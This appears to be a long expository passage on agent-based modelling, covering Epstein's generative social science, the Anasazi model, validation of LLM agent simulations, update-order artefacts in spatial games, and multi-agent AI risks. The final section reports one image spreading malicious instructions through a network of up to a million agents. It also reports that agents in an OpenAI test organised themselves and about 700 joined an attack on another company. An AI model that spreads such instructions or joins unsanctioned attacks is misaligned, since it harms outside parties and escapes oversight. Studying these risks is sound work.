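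The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the agents. Under deferred acceptance, LLM agents also told the truth much more often than people, who did so about 30% to 72% of the time in earlier experiments. But the agents' honesty did not consistently follow the incentives. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which participants swap places, did not always produce more truthful reports than a modified form of deferred acceptance in which participants can gain by lying.

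The agents may therefore have told the truth out of habit or because of the prompt, rather than because they recognised that lying was useless. The reason may not matter for these markets, but it would matter if a new prompt or model changed the habit, because strategy-proofness alone would not ensure that the agents kept telling the truth.

### What a factor of 5/2 leaves possible

Even when all the assumptions hold, a bound of 5/2 may be too loose to rule out harm. If the best possible average delay in a hospital's computer network is 20 seconds, the bound allows an average of 50, even if delays above 30 seconds endanger patients. The best possible outcome may also be harmful, and a bound on the average still allows very long delays for a few people.

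Averages over time can also hide rare disasters. Suppose the best possible cost is 1 per round and regret is negligible. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound allows a total cost of 2,500, so 999 rounds could cost 1 each and the remaining round 1,501. The bound still limits how often bad rounds occur. No round can cost less than 1, so the average excess over the best cost is at most 1.5. A round that costs ten times the best has an excess of 9, so at most one round in six can be that bad. A planner who could tolerate only one such round in a thousand would need a tighter bound or more information about how the agents behave.

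## Growing a pattern as a way of explaining it

The modeller Joshua Epstein (1999) argued in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* that explaining how a social pattern forms means showing how many separate agents, each acting on local information, could produce it. A modeller gives agents plausible rules, lets them interact and checks whether the pattern appears, which Epstein calls growing the pattern. A bound on traffic delays can hold without anyone knowing how the drivers came to choose their roads, but by Epstein's standard an account that leaves out those choices does not explain the traffic. If explanation requires growing the pattern, simulation might be indispensable even where a formula predicts the outcome.

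### Epstein's motto

The 1999 motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, shortened the ending to "you didn't explain it" and put the claim into logical notation:

∀x(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex).

Gx means that someone has grown the pattern x, and Ex means that someone has explained it. If nobody has grown a pattern, nobody has explained it, so growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it.

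Epstein denies that growing a pattern is sufficient to explain it. If a model reproduced an ancient settlement pattern with households that stumble around backwards and blindfolded, nobody would accept it as an account of how people lived. A rule that generates a pattern is only a candidate explanation, and choosing among candidates requires other evidence, such as psychology experiments.

Some critics object that simulations, unlike equations, are not deductive. Epstein replies that every run is a strict deduction, with the rule and the starting state as premises and each step following from them. This holds even when a run uses random draws, because a deterministic generator produces them. The conclusion can be a pattern instead of an exact state. Suppose three people share six units of wealth, and the pattern to explain is a 3:2:1 split. A run succeeds if it ends in any of the six ways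 to assign those shares to the three people.

A single run proves only that one rule, with one starting state and one sequence of random draws, leads to the pattern. Modellers usually want to know whether the rule typically does so, and finding out takes many runs. Epstein describes this as induction over a sample of theorems.

Epstein also uses the link with deduction to reject the idea that emergence is mysterious. C. D. Broad held that some properties of wholes cannot be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts. But growing a property in a model is a way of deducing it, so nothing that a modeller can grow is emergent in Broad's sense. In one example, from 1925, Broad said that nothing known about oxygen and hydrogen separately gave any reason to expect them to combine. By the end of the decade, quantum mechanics had begun to explain chemical bonds. Epstein's argument does not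 apply to Bedau's weak emergence, because weak emergence requires that a derivation exist.

### The Artificial Anasazi

The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, farmed Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona until they abandoned it around AD 1300. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) tried to grow the valley's history from AD 800 onwards. They had a reconstruction of how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, and archaeological surveys of where people had lived and in what numbers.

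Each agent is a household of five people, which needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If a household expects its stores and next harvest to fall short, it takes the nearest free plot that could feed it and settles close by. If there is no such plot, it leaves the valley. Grown-up daughters start new households, and old households die out.

An earlier version of the model reproduced the rises and falls in population but had far too many people. Whenever the modellers changed the agents' parameters to reduce the numbers, the population collapsed too early. In the 2002 version, households could differ in how long they lasted, when they stopped having children and how readily they split. The modellers also adjusted the average harvest and its variability. They searched for the values of all eight parameters that best matched the historical number of households.

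The simulated population then followed the historical curve fairly closely, although it was too low for the first 200 years and too high at its peak just after 1100. Settlements clustered along the boundaries between farming zones, and the population gradually moved north, as it had in reality. But the simulated population never left the valley entirely. In the model, the land could have supported a smaller population after 1300, so Axtell and colleagues infer that social or cultural factors led the last inhabitants to leave. They conclude that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

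Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Agreement with the number of households is a weak test, because the modellers chose the parameters to achieve it. The clustering follows partly from the rules, which place households near their fields but on less productive land. The northward movement is better evidence because nobody fitted the model to it, although it may reflect where the good land was more than how households chose among plots.

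Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler estimate, the number of households that the valley's land could feed each year. This estimate leaves out decisions and family histories and uses only the harvest data and two fitted numbers, for the average harvest and its variability. Janssen found that the model's success depended on these two numbers and that the households' behaviour added "only a modest improvement", so most of the population curve could be predicted without simulating households. In the paper's tables, the best-fitting harvest level was also similar with and without simulated households, at 56% of the original setting with them and 54% or 56% without them, depending on the measure of error.

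### Explanations that grow nothing

Janssen's estimate poses a difficulty for the claim that a pattern must be grown to be explained. The number of people the valley could feed seems to explain most of the rise and fall in its population. Epstein could answer that this does not show how households found the land. But if many ways of finding it would have produced nearly the same population curve, an explanation of the curve loses little by leaving them out.

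Equilibrium explanations also account for a pattern without growing it. In Pigou's example, everyone keeps using the narrow road because nobody would save time by switching. In 1999 Epstein accepted that proving that a pattern is a Nash equilibrium "arguably does explain its persistence", and he limited the motto to how patterns form. The 2005 motto drops this limit, which makes it much harder to defend.

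A good argument supports the narrower version. An equilibrium can exist without the population ever reaching it. Epstein cites a model of economic classes in which the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. With more than 100 agents and memory lengths above 10, that time is astronomical, so such an equilibrium cannot explain a pattern that people observe today.

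Still, one can show without running a model how agents reach a pattern. The rumour equation and the traffic stability condition both do this, and both answer Epstein's question about local interactions. Epstein might well accept them, since the 1999 paper allows for growing a pattern without a computer and calls a theorem "better than no theorem". On this reading, the motto requires a derivation from the agents' behaviour, and simulation is only one way to provide it.

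Some statistical explanations do not meet even this standard. When thousands of agents fail independently, the total number of failures stays close to its average because independent variations largely cancel out. This is true whatever makes each agent fail. Growing the result from one rule would give an example but would not show why the rule makes no difference. Batterman made a similar point about lattices that share a critical exponent.

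In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) excludes another kind of statistical account, regressions that relate one aggregate quantity to another, because that relation itself needs to be grown. This is fair when a regression only records a correlation. But Epstein also calls the motto's point "purely definitional". If he defines explaining as growing, no counterexample can refute the motto, but the motto gives nobody a reason to reject other kinds of explanation.

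The essay's practical argument is stronger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could use equations to estimate how many people needed vaccination, but persuading frightened or misinformed people to get vaccinated required understanding individuals. Someone who wants to change a pattern by changing what agents know or do needs a model that represents the agents' knowledge and behavior.

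### Many rules, one history

Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, questions how much a successful simulation explains, and compares the Anasazi model with a simulated car crash. Engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the properties of each and apply the laws of mechanics. Because there is strong evidence for those laws, the simulation can explain why a windscreen broke.

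The household rules have no such support. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and they left no record of how they made decisions. Other small farming societies differ widely in how much they share and cooperate, so they are uncertain substitutes. Experiments would not easily fill the gap either, because the model applies the same rules during first settlement, rapid growth, slow decline and collapse, and people may behave differently in each.

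Grüne-Yanoff adds that if researchers tested behaviour in all the relevant social conditions, they would no longer need the simulation. This goes too far, because experiments could establish how each household responds without showing what hundreds of them would do together over five centuries.

The main objection is that indefinitely many other rules would match the history equally well. Grüne-Yanoff therefore concludes that the model offers only a possible analysis of how the society worked and does not identify the actual causes. His example of a rival model, a version with individual people as agents, is poor because Axtell and colleagues had suggested it but not built it. Later work supplied better examples.

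A model can refute a claim that something is impossible by showing a possible cause. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of neighbourhoods, households accept mixed areas but move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and they can still end up almost completely segregated. Segregation can therefore arise without anyone wanting it. But the model does not show that such preferences caused segregation in any real city. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that it omits leading explanations such as structural racism and redlining, the denial of loans to particular neighbourhoods.

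The same caution applies when a model fails to grow a pattern. The Anasazi model does not empty the valley, so its rules and environment together are not enough to produce that outcome. Poor harvests could still have been the underlying cause. If households also left whenever too few neighbours remained, a drought that drove out some of them might have emptied the valley. Axtell and colleagues suggest that the population may have become too small to maintain its institutions.

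### Searching for the rules that fit

Inverse generative social science starts from the pattern and searches for rules that produce it. The modeller specifies only the building blocks of the rules and how they may combine. An evolutionary algorithm then generates rules, keeps those whose results come closest to the pattern, and combines and alters them over many generations. Epstein welcomes finding several successful rules, because researchers can then look for evidence that distinguishes them.

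Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, applied the method to the Anasazi model. They replaced the rule that households take the nearest suitable plot with combinations of nine factors, including soil quality, the previous year's yield and the presence of neighbours. They ran the search 20 times, each time evolving 50 rules over 100 generations. Fifteen of the 20 winning rules matched the number of households better than the best published fit of the original model. Some of the results were:

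| Preferred plot | Error in each search the rule won |
|---|---|
| Best on a combination of six factors | 687 |
| Best soil | 706, 729 |
| Highest yield last year | 714 |
| In a different farming zone | 715, 724, 730, 753 |
| Nearest (original model, best published fit) | 734 |

These rules imply quite different ways of life, and they are hard to rank from these scores. The rule of moving to a different zone came out best in four searches, but its errors differed by up to 38 points between them, because chance and small changes in other parameters affect each run. The best score for good soil differs from the original model's score by only 28 points.

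Gunaratne and Garibay therefore ran a fairer test, with 100 runs each of the original rule and three new ones that favoured good soil. The new rules fitted significantly better, and the researchers conclude that they falsified the assumption that households cared only about distance. The result makes that assumption less plausible, but they compared the rules only by the number of households. They did not check where the simulated settlements appeared, which might have helped distinguish between the rules.

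All 20 winning rules assumed that households knew about every available plot in the valley. Gunaratne and Garibay take this as a sign that the real inhabitants knew the valley well. A feature that all the successful rules share is better supported than the details of any one rule. However, an evolutionary search finds only some of the rules that fit, and only rules that can be made from the building blocks it is given.

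Forecasters can use a family of rules without deciding which is true. If every rule that fits the past predicts that a drought would halve the population, the choice among them hardly matters for that forecast. If their predictions differ, the differences show what to measure next. Epstein compares such families to the sets of models that hurricane forecasters use to draw a cone of possible paths.

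### When the rule is a language model

In a simulation with LLM agents, the modeller writes a prompt and the language model supplies the behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg trace the recent growth of such simulations to a 2023 paper whose agents lived in a world like that of the game *The Sims*. These agents can remember, plan and hold conversations, which answers the old complaint that simulated people are too simple. But Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLM agents probably make explanation harder.

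When a language model drives the agents, nobody can read the rule they follow, because each answer depends on billions of parameters, so a modeller may grow a pattern without knowing which behaviour produced it. The agents may also exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they are supposed to represent, or "remember" events that never happened to them. Their behaviour is unstable too. When Itkin described the same inflation figure more dramatically, the Phillips curve disappeared. An update to the language model could have a similar effect.

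A subtler problem is that the language model may have learnt the pattern from its training texts. Schelling's agents have no concept of segregation, so the pattern has to come from their interaction. An LLM's training texts probably include many descriptions of segregated cities and of Schelling's model. If LLM agents form segregated neighbourhoods, they may be reproducing what those texts describe. The macro outcome would then already be present in the agent rule, and growing it would explain very little.

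Defenders can reply that nobody can read the rules in people's heads either, and that LLM agents can be tested in ways that people can't. A modeller can ask an LLM the same question many times, as Baumann and Starnini did, and repeat this for every relevant situation. The resulting table of responses can then stand in for the rule that nobody can read. A modeller can also remove parts of a simulation one at a time, as Itkin did by having agents toss coins instead of deciding whether to work.

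The same approach can help to detect a learnt pattern. Suppose LLM agents play depositors and a bank run develops. The modeller could repeat the simulation with agents that cannot see what the others are doing. If they all still withdraw their money in the same week, their interaction did not cause the run. The modeller could also change the names and details of a famous case to test whether the agents' behaviour depends on recognising it.

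These tests can identify what produces a pattern inside the simulation, but whether the result applies elsewhere depends on what the agents represent. Grüne-Yanoff's objection remains if they represent voters or ancient farmers, because people may respond differently from the simulated agents. But if they represent a real population of LLM agents with the same model, prompts and tools, researchers can directly measure the rule those agents follow, which is the kind of evidence the Anasazi model lacked.

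### Checking simulations against reality

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations that use LLM agents. They drew on earlier surveys and a March 2025 database search that returned 35 results before screening. They classify validation methods by two criteria: whether the method uses outside evidence, and whether it relies on judgement or measurement. Asking people whether the agents seem human uses outside evidence but relies on judgement. Comparing the results statistically with real data uses both outside evidence and measurement. Varying the inputs to see how much the results change relies on measurement but uses no outside evidence.

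Many of the studies relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the agents were believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately establish what Larooij and Törnberg call operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations it is meant to cover. Believability is a particularly weak test for language models because they are trained to produce plausible text. A simulated economy could have the wrong unemployment rate even if each of its thousand agents talked convincingly about money.

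Agent-based modelling has a history of poor validation. Larooij and Törnberg describe an earlier replication crisis, in which researchers could almost never reproduce published models and traced some findings to software bugs. They repeat John von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. The billions of parameters in a language model pose a somewhat different problem. The modeller does not adjust them to match the target, but training may already have done so if the texts included the history that the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

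*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits, which check whether a finding still holds after changes that should not matter, such as a reworded prompt or a different language model. Itkin's Phillips curve would fail such an audit. But an audit could miss an error that all the models share, such as a stereotype common in their training texts.

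Because operational validity depends on purpose, a simulation that only suggests hypotheses can meet a lower standard than one that guides policy. A demanding test for forecasting is to compare the simulation with events that happened after the language model's training data ended, which the model cannot have learned about in training. A simulation that repeatedly passed this test would be useful for prediction even if nobody could explain its agents' behavior. But it would not yet meet Epstein's standard for explanation, which requires a plausible account of the agents as well as the right result.

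## Simulation results as evidence

Epstein argued that every simulation run is a strict deduction, but people usually run simulations to learn about real populations. How far a run supports conclusions about those populations depends on what kind of evidence it is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Arguments or experiments

In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) holds that simulations are arguments, with the model's assumptions as premises and the output as the conclusion. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) apply this view to simulations that use random draws. They argue that randomness adds no new way of finding things out, because the conclusions are still inferred from assumptions built into the program. If the output is false of the world, either a premise is false or a step in the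 inference is wrong.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that a simulation study is an experiment on a physical system, the programmed computer. Researchers set the computer up, start it and observe what it does. The result of a traffic simulation applies to a real motorway if the computer and the motorway are alike in the relevant ways, even though they are made of different materials.

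This describes what modellers do, but the computer is an odd object of study. If a faulty memory chip changed one cell during a run of the Game of Life, modellers would discard the run rather than treat the new pattern as a discovery, because the rule determines the right answer. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a middle position. The paper accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that people use or justify them as arguments, and calls them "surrogate experiments".

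Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued in 2005 that simulations and experiments can both surprise researchers, but that only experiments can confound them by producing behaviour that their theory cannot explain. For example, the drivers in the Nagoya Dome were extremely cautious on the first day. Simulated drivers could not have become cautious unless a programmer had allowed for it.

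Despite this advantage, experiments are not always better evidence than simulations. A simulation of the planets' orbits predicts the next eclipse better than any laboratory experiment because the evidence for its premises is so strong, but few agent rules have comparable support.

### Results that nobody can follow

Even if a simulation is an argument, it may be too long for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter to its justification. Some simulations are opaque to every human because nobody could live long enough to read all the steps.

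One response is that reliability can replace understanding. People trust a pocket calculator without understanding its circuits, because it has given correct answers whenever they could check. Modellers can test a simulation the same way. A program for the rumour model should leave about 20.3% of a large population uninformed when k = 1, and a program for the Game of Life should show the R pentomino settling at step 1,103.

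Tests of a simulation program are good evidence that it works, but only for results similar to those tested. A program that gives accurate averages may still give inaccurate results for rare events. Someone has to understand the model well enough to recognise when a new question differs from those on which it has proved reliable.

### What each method can get wrong

Proofs, simulations and experiments are open to different errors:

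| Method | Errors in reaching the result | Errors in applying it to a real population |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A false step | The population violates an assumption, or is too small for a theorem about large ones |
| Simulation | A bug, rounding, too few runs or runs that are too short | Real agents follow other rules, or the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the model |
| Experiment | Faulty measurement, or chance differences between groups | The participants or the setting are unrepresentative |

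A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the cases someone has run. Unlike proofs and simulations, an experiment includes causes the researchers do not know about.

Modellers check simulations in two ways. Verification tests whether the program implements the model correctly, and validation tests whether the model fits the world well enough for its purpose. Verification has to cover numerical precision as well as bugs, because limited precision can spoil the results of even a correctly written program, as it does with the doubling map.

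Verification and validation can each succeed without the other. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of households will leave a town, but a bug raises the program's output to 35%. If 35% then leave, the faulty program will appear validated. A close match with data therefore cannot replace verification. Validation has its own problems, and Larooij and Törnberg found it especially weak in simulations with LLM agents.

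The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulation, in a broad sense, as a process that includes choosing a model, implementing it, studying the output and justifying the conclusions. Some errors enter during implementation, when a programmer has to decide details that the theory leaves open. The result may then be an artefact, meaning it comes from a feature of the model that corresponds to nothing in the real system. Verification will not detect the artefact if the model's written description includes the same feature.

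### Two agents who copy each other

The order in which agents update is one such detail. Suppose Ann says yes, Bob says no, and each copies the other. If they update at the same time, they swap opinions at every step. If they take turns and Ann updates first, she switches to no, and they agree from then on. If Bob updates first, they agree on yes.

*A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (Fatès, 2014) describes a range of possibilities between these two. At each step, each agent independently updates with probability α, called the synchrony rate. Ann and Bob reach agreement as soon as exactly one of them updates, which has probability 2α(1 − α) at each step. On average this takes two steps if α is 0.5, about six if it is 0.9 and about 50 if it is 0.99. They disagree for ever only if α is 1.

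If no agent would change its state, as when Ann and Bob agree, the order of updating makes no difference. But Fatès notes that repeating cycles disappear when the order is random, so if a simulated population oscillates for ever, the updating scheme may be the cause. The scheme can also affect how hard a population is to predict, as in the PSPACE-completeness result for majority voting in groups.

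### Nowak and May's grid

The order in which players update their strategies was decisive in a well-known dispute about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If everyone plays everyone else and successful strategies spread, defection takes over. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a grid instead. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, they meant their model to show that local interaction can maintain cooperation indefinitely.

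Each player is either a cooperator or a defector. In every round, it plays against its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator scores 1 for each cooperator it meets, a defector scores b for each cooperator, and neither scores anything against a defector. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all players updating simultaneously.

Some of the consequences can be calculated by hand. Suppose b is 1.83 and a straight edge separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the edge meets six cooperators, counting itself, and scores 6. A defector on the edge meets three and scores 5.49, so it switches and the cooperators advance. But a defector at the corner of a square block of defectors meets five cooperators and scores 9.15. A cooperator can score at most 9, so the defectors advance at the corners.

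Both things happen when 3b is less than 6 and 5b is greater than 9, so b must lie between 1.8 and 2. The result is a constantly changing mixture. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes a version without self-play, where the corresponding range is 1.6 to 1.67. In that version, the share of cooperators settles at about 30% from most starting states, while the pattern keeps changing.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated Nowak and May's experiment on a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the centre. When all players updated at once, the same symmetrical pattern appeared as in Nowak and May's work. When players updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations (one generation is an average of one update per player). This happened from every starting state that included a defector.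 Huberman and Glance objected that societies seldom have a clock that makes everyone act at once.

The straight edge helps to explain the difference. Suppose that one defector on it switches before the others:

```
before            after one switch

D D D D D         D D D D D
D D D D D         D D C D D
C C C C C         C C C C C
C C C C C         C C C C C
```

The defectors on either side of the new cooperator now meet four cooperators and score 7.32. The best cooperators next to them score only 7, so these two defectors no longer switch. If the new cooperator is updated next, it switches back. When the whole edge updates at once, no defector gains a fourth cooperator in this way. This is only one kind of boundary, but Nowak argues more generally that random updating breaks up straight lines and that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

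### The reply of 1994

Nowak and May replied in 1994 with Sebastian Bonhoeffer. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) reports that the three found cooperation also survives one-at-a-time updating for some values of b. The two update orders give different long-run results when b is between 1.8 and 2, but similar results for some other values. The edge calculation fits this, because if b is 1.7, the defectors beside the new cooperator score only 6.8, so they switch to cooperation too.

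The reply also defended simultaneous updating as realistic for many organisms, which interact in one phase and reproduce in the next. Saif and Gade mention that traffic models, too, behave more realistically when all the cars move together rather than one at a time. Huberman and Glance had shown that the published patterns depended on simultaneous updating, but not that cooperation on a grid always does.

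Saif and Gade studied the cases in between by letting each player update with probability p at every step, with b set to 1.83. Cooperation lasted only if p was above about 0.9. Slightly below that value, cooperators died out only after a long time, which grew exponentially as p approached the threshold. A modeller who stopped the simulation too early would have concluded that cooperation was permanent.

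Huberman and Glance found that when players moved one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, they cooperated more the longer the delay. A model therefore needs to specify when agents receive information as well as when they act.

### The copying rule mattered more

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested the issue much more widely, simulating 1,681 two-player, two-strategy games that covered the prisoner's dilemma and three other types. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, using both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. The choice between them seldom made much difference. Under Nowak and May's rule of copying the best neighbour, it made an important difference only in a small group of games, including the one Huberman and Glance had studied.

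The copying rule had a much larger effect. Under another common rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour scored higher, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. The grid's benefit to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then almost disappears. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that a grid stops helping cooperation at b ≈ 1.7 if players copy the best neighbour, but at only about 1.15 under the random-neighbour rule. Huberman and Glance had kept the original copying rule, so their test could not have revealed this.

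An earlier study concluded that the copying rule hardly mattered. Roca and colleagues point out that its simulations ran for only 48 steps on a 51-by-51 grid, where the population needs well over 1,000 to settle because clusters of cooperators can take a long time to spread.

Updating order can also have the opposite effect. In the Snowdrift game, the best response to a defector is to cooperate, just as a driver stuck behind a snowdrift is better off digging if the other driver won't. EvoLudo, a website with interactive simulations, gives an example in which this game produces more cooperation when players update at different times.

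### The Game of Life without a clock

The Game of Life also depends on simultaneous updating. If cells update one at a time, a blinker's row of three has four equally likely first changes: either end cell dies, or a cell is born directly above or below the middle. If an end cell dies, the other two each have one living neighbour, so they die too. If a cell is born, the pattern has four living cells and continues to grow. The blinker therefore never oscillates, and it has a 50% chance of dying out immediately.

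Fatès describes early experiments by Hugues Bersini and Vincent Detours in which the Game of Life, updated one cell at a time, could freeze into a labyrinth-like pattern. Bersini and Detours concluded that updating this way stabilised the game. But their grids were no larger than 20 by 20 cells, and later work showed that the effect depended on this small size, which was as arbitrary a choice as the updating method they were testing.

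Blok and Bergersen (1999), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"*, updated a random fraction of the cells at each step. As they reduced this fraction from 100%, they found a sharp transition, at a critical fraction, from patterns that settle down to patterns that keep changing. This transition explains why the ordinary game had seemed to reach a critical point without anyone tuning it.

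Rule 110, which is Turing-complete, is similarly sensitive. Fatès lists it among the rules whose long-run share of black cells changes abruptly as soon as the cells no longer all update at once. Proofs about what such automata can compute therefore do not automatically apply to populations whose members update at different times.

Agents without a common clock can behave as if they had one, but only if they follow a more complicated rule. In Katsuhiko Nakamura's method, each cell stores its previous state and waits for its neighbours to catch up before it updates again. *Asynchronous Game of Life*, by Lee, Adachi and colleagues, describes a version of the Game of Life with eight states per cell instead of two, which reproduces the original exactly whatever order the cells update in.

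### Updating order with LLM agents

El and colleagues had their LLM agents answer in simultaneous rounds, which they warn can create oscillations. In most settings, the most common agents were those that never changed their answer, followed by those that changed it more than twice in eight rounds, as Ann and Bob would. El and colleagues report similar results with asynchronous updating, so the simultaneous rounds probably did not cause their main findings.

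Simultaneous rounds accurately describe some LLM systems. El and colleagues mention Mixture-of-Agents, where each agent reads what all the others wrote in the previous round. A scheduler could also wake thousands of agents in the same second. But assistants that act whenever their users need them have no common clock. A system's developers can check its schedule to see which description fits, which is easier than finding out when people make decisions.

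### Checks that would have caught the errors

Most of these errors would have been caught by changing one feature of the simulation and running it again:

- Update the agents together, one at a time, and at a few synchrony rates in between. *Timing matters* (2010) recommends simultaneous updating only when there is good reason to think that the real system has a common clock, and advises testing its effect even then.
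- Double the size of the population until the result stops changing. This would have shown that the frozen labyrinths depended on the small grid.
- Make the runs ten times as long, and start some with few cooperators and others with many. If the two sets still differ, either they have not settled or there is more than one possible outcome.
- Use several sequences of random draws. In some automata, Fatès reports, two different starting states soon become identical if their cells update in the same random order. Someone who used only one sequence might think that the rule alone determined the outcome, when it also depended on the draws.
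- Replace the decision rule with other plausible ones, as Roca and colleagues did.
- Compare the program with exact results where these exist. *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (2016) mentions a mathematical analysis that made it possible to verify Nowak and May's simulations.

Checking a simulation result thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Roca and colleagues' design allowed for up to 17 trillion player updates for each combination of network, copying rule and updating order. That many decisions by LLM agents would be unaffordable, so a modeller would have to test only a few combinations or replace the agents with a simpler fitted rule.

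A result that passes every check could still be wrong about the world if all the versions share a false assumption. Failed checks don't make a result useless, because it can still help identify what to measure. Saif and Gade's threshold, for example, gives field biologists a reason to measure what share of a population changes strategy at the same time. If only half do, their model predicts that cooperation will die out when b is 1.83.

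## Forecasting harm in large populations of AI agents

Some harms from releasing thousands of LLM agents never show up when a company tests the agents one at a time before release.

### Harms that take more than one agent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, that a system can work as intended by itself and still contribute to serious harm across a network. One cause is error propagation, in which information becomes corrupted as it passes between agents. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing just 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite would be enough to produce this drop.

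Deliberate corruption can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which one manipulated image spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only as the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at every step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

Correlated failure occurs when many agents share a weakness, often because they run on the same model. Agents that react to the same signal in the same way can also destabilise a market. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

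A third kind of harm comes from social dilemmas, situations in which selfish incentives conflict with the collective good. Agents that each take as much as they can may exhaust a shared resource. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention that programs gathering training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline. In price collusion, by contrast, agents harm everyone else by cooperating.

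Agents may also start interacting when nobody intended them to. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found one another and organised themselves, and roughly 700 joined an attack on another company, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### A bias that appears at the third interaction

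In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how groups of 24 LLM agents settle on a shared name for something. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt described its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15.

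Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory showed no significant preference between them in any of the four models, yet populations of every model favoured one letter.

For Llama 3.1, the bias appeared at the third interaction. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with an even chance, but 56.3% in their third. Agents that had failed twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, played Q next 45% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, agents played M next 85% of the time, whereas agents that treated the letters alike would have played it 45% of the time.

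The figure of 56.3% is the average of one agent's measured responses to the eight most likely histories, so the bias was already in the agent rule. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that one cannot easily deduce the collective bias by analysing isolated agents. This holds for agents with empty memories, so a useful test of a single agent has to include the kinds of history the agent will have when deployed.

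The researchers also started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population started with. In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed even without committed agents.

In these experiments, any two agents could meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave agents fixed contacts and simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Like Itkin, they replaced the language models with measured responses, in this case one for every memory an agent could have. With 10,000 agents on a network with large hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was about 3% if they occupied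 the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

A test in which any two agents can meet may make a population look safer than it is. For agents based on the model Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took a median of 29% of the population in that setting, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed contacts. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24% to 31%.

Whether agents agree at all can depend on whether their contacts are fixed. Llama agents choosing between the words "young" and "old" never reached agreement when any agent could interact with any other, but always did when each had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the contacts before every interaction, the agents again failed to agree. A mean-field approximation, which ignores lasting ties between neighbours, would have predicted the wrong outcome for the agents with fixed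 contacts.

### Selfish assistants in large groups

Willis and colleagues tested whether LLM agents would look after a common good. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and half for one that served the agent itself ("Selfish"). Since the code runs without further queries to the model, the researchers could study groups of up to 256 agents. They used three games of 20 rounds each:

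- In the public goods game, the game doubles every contribution and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.
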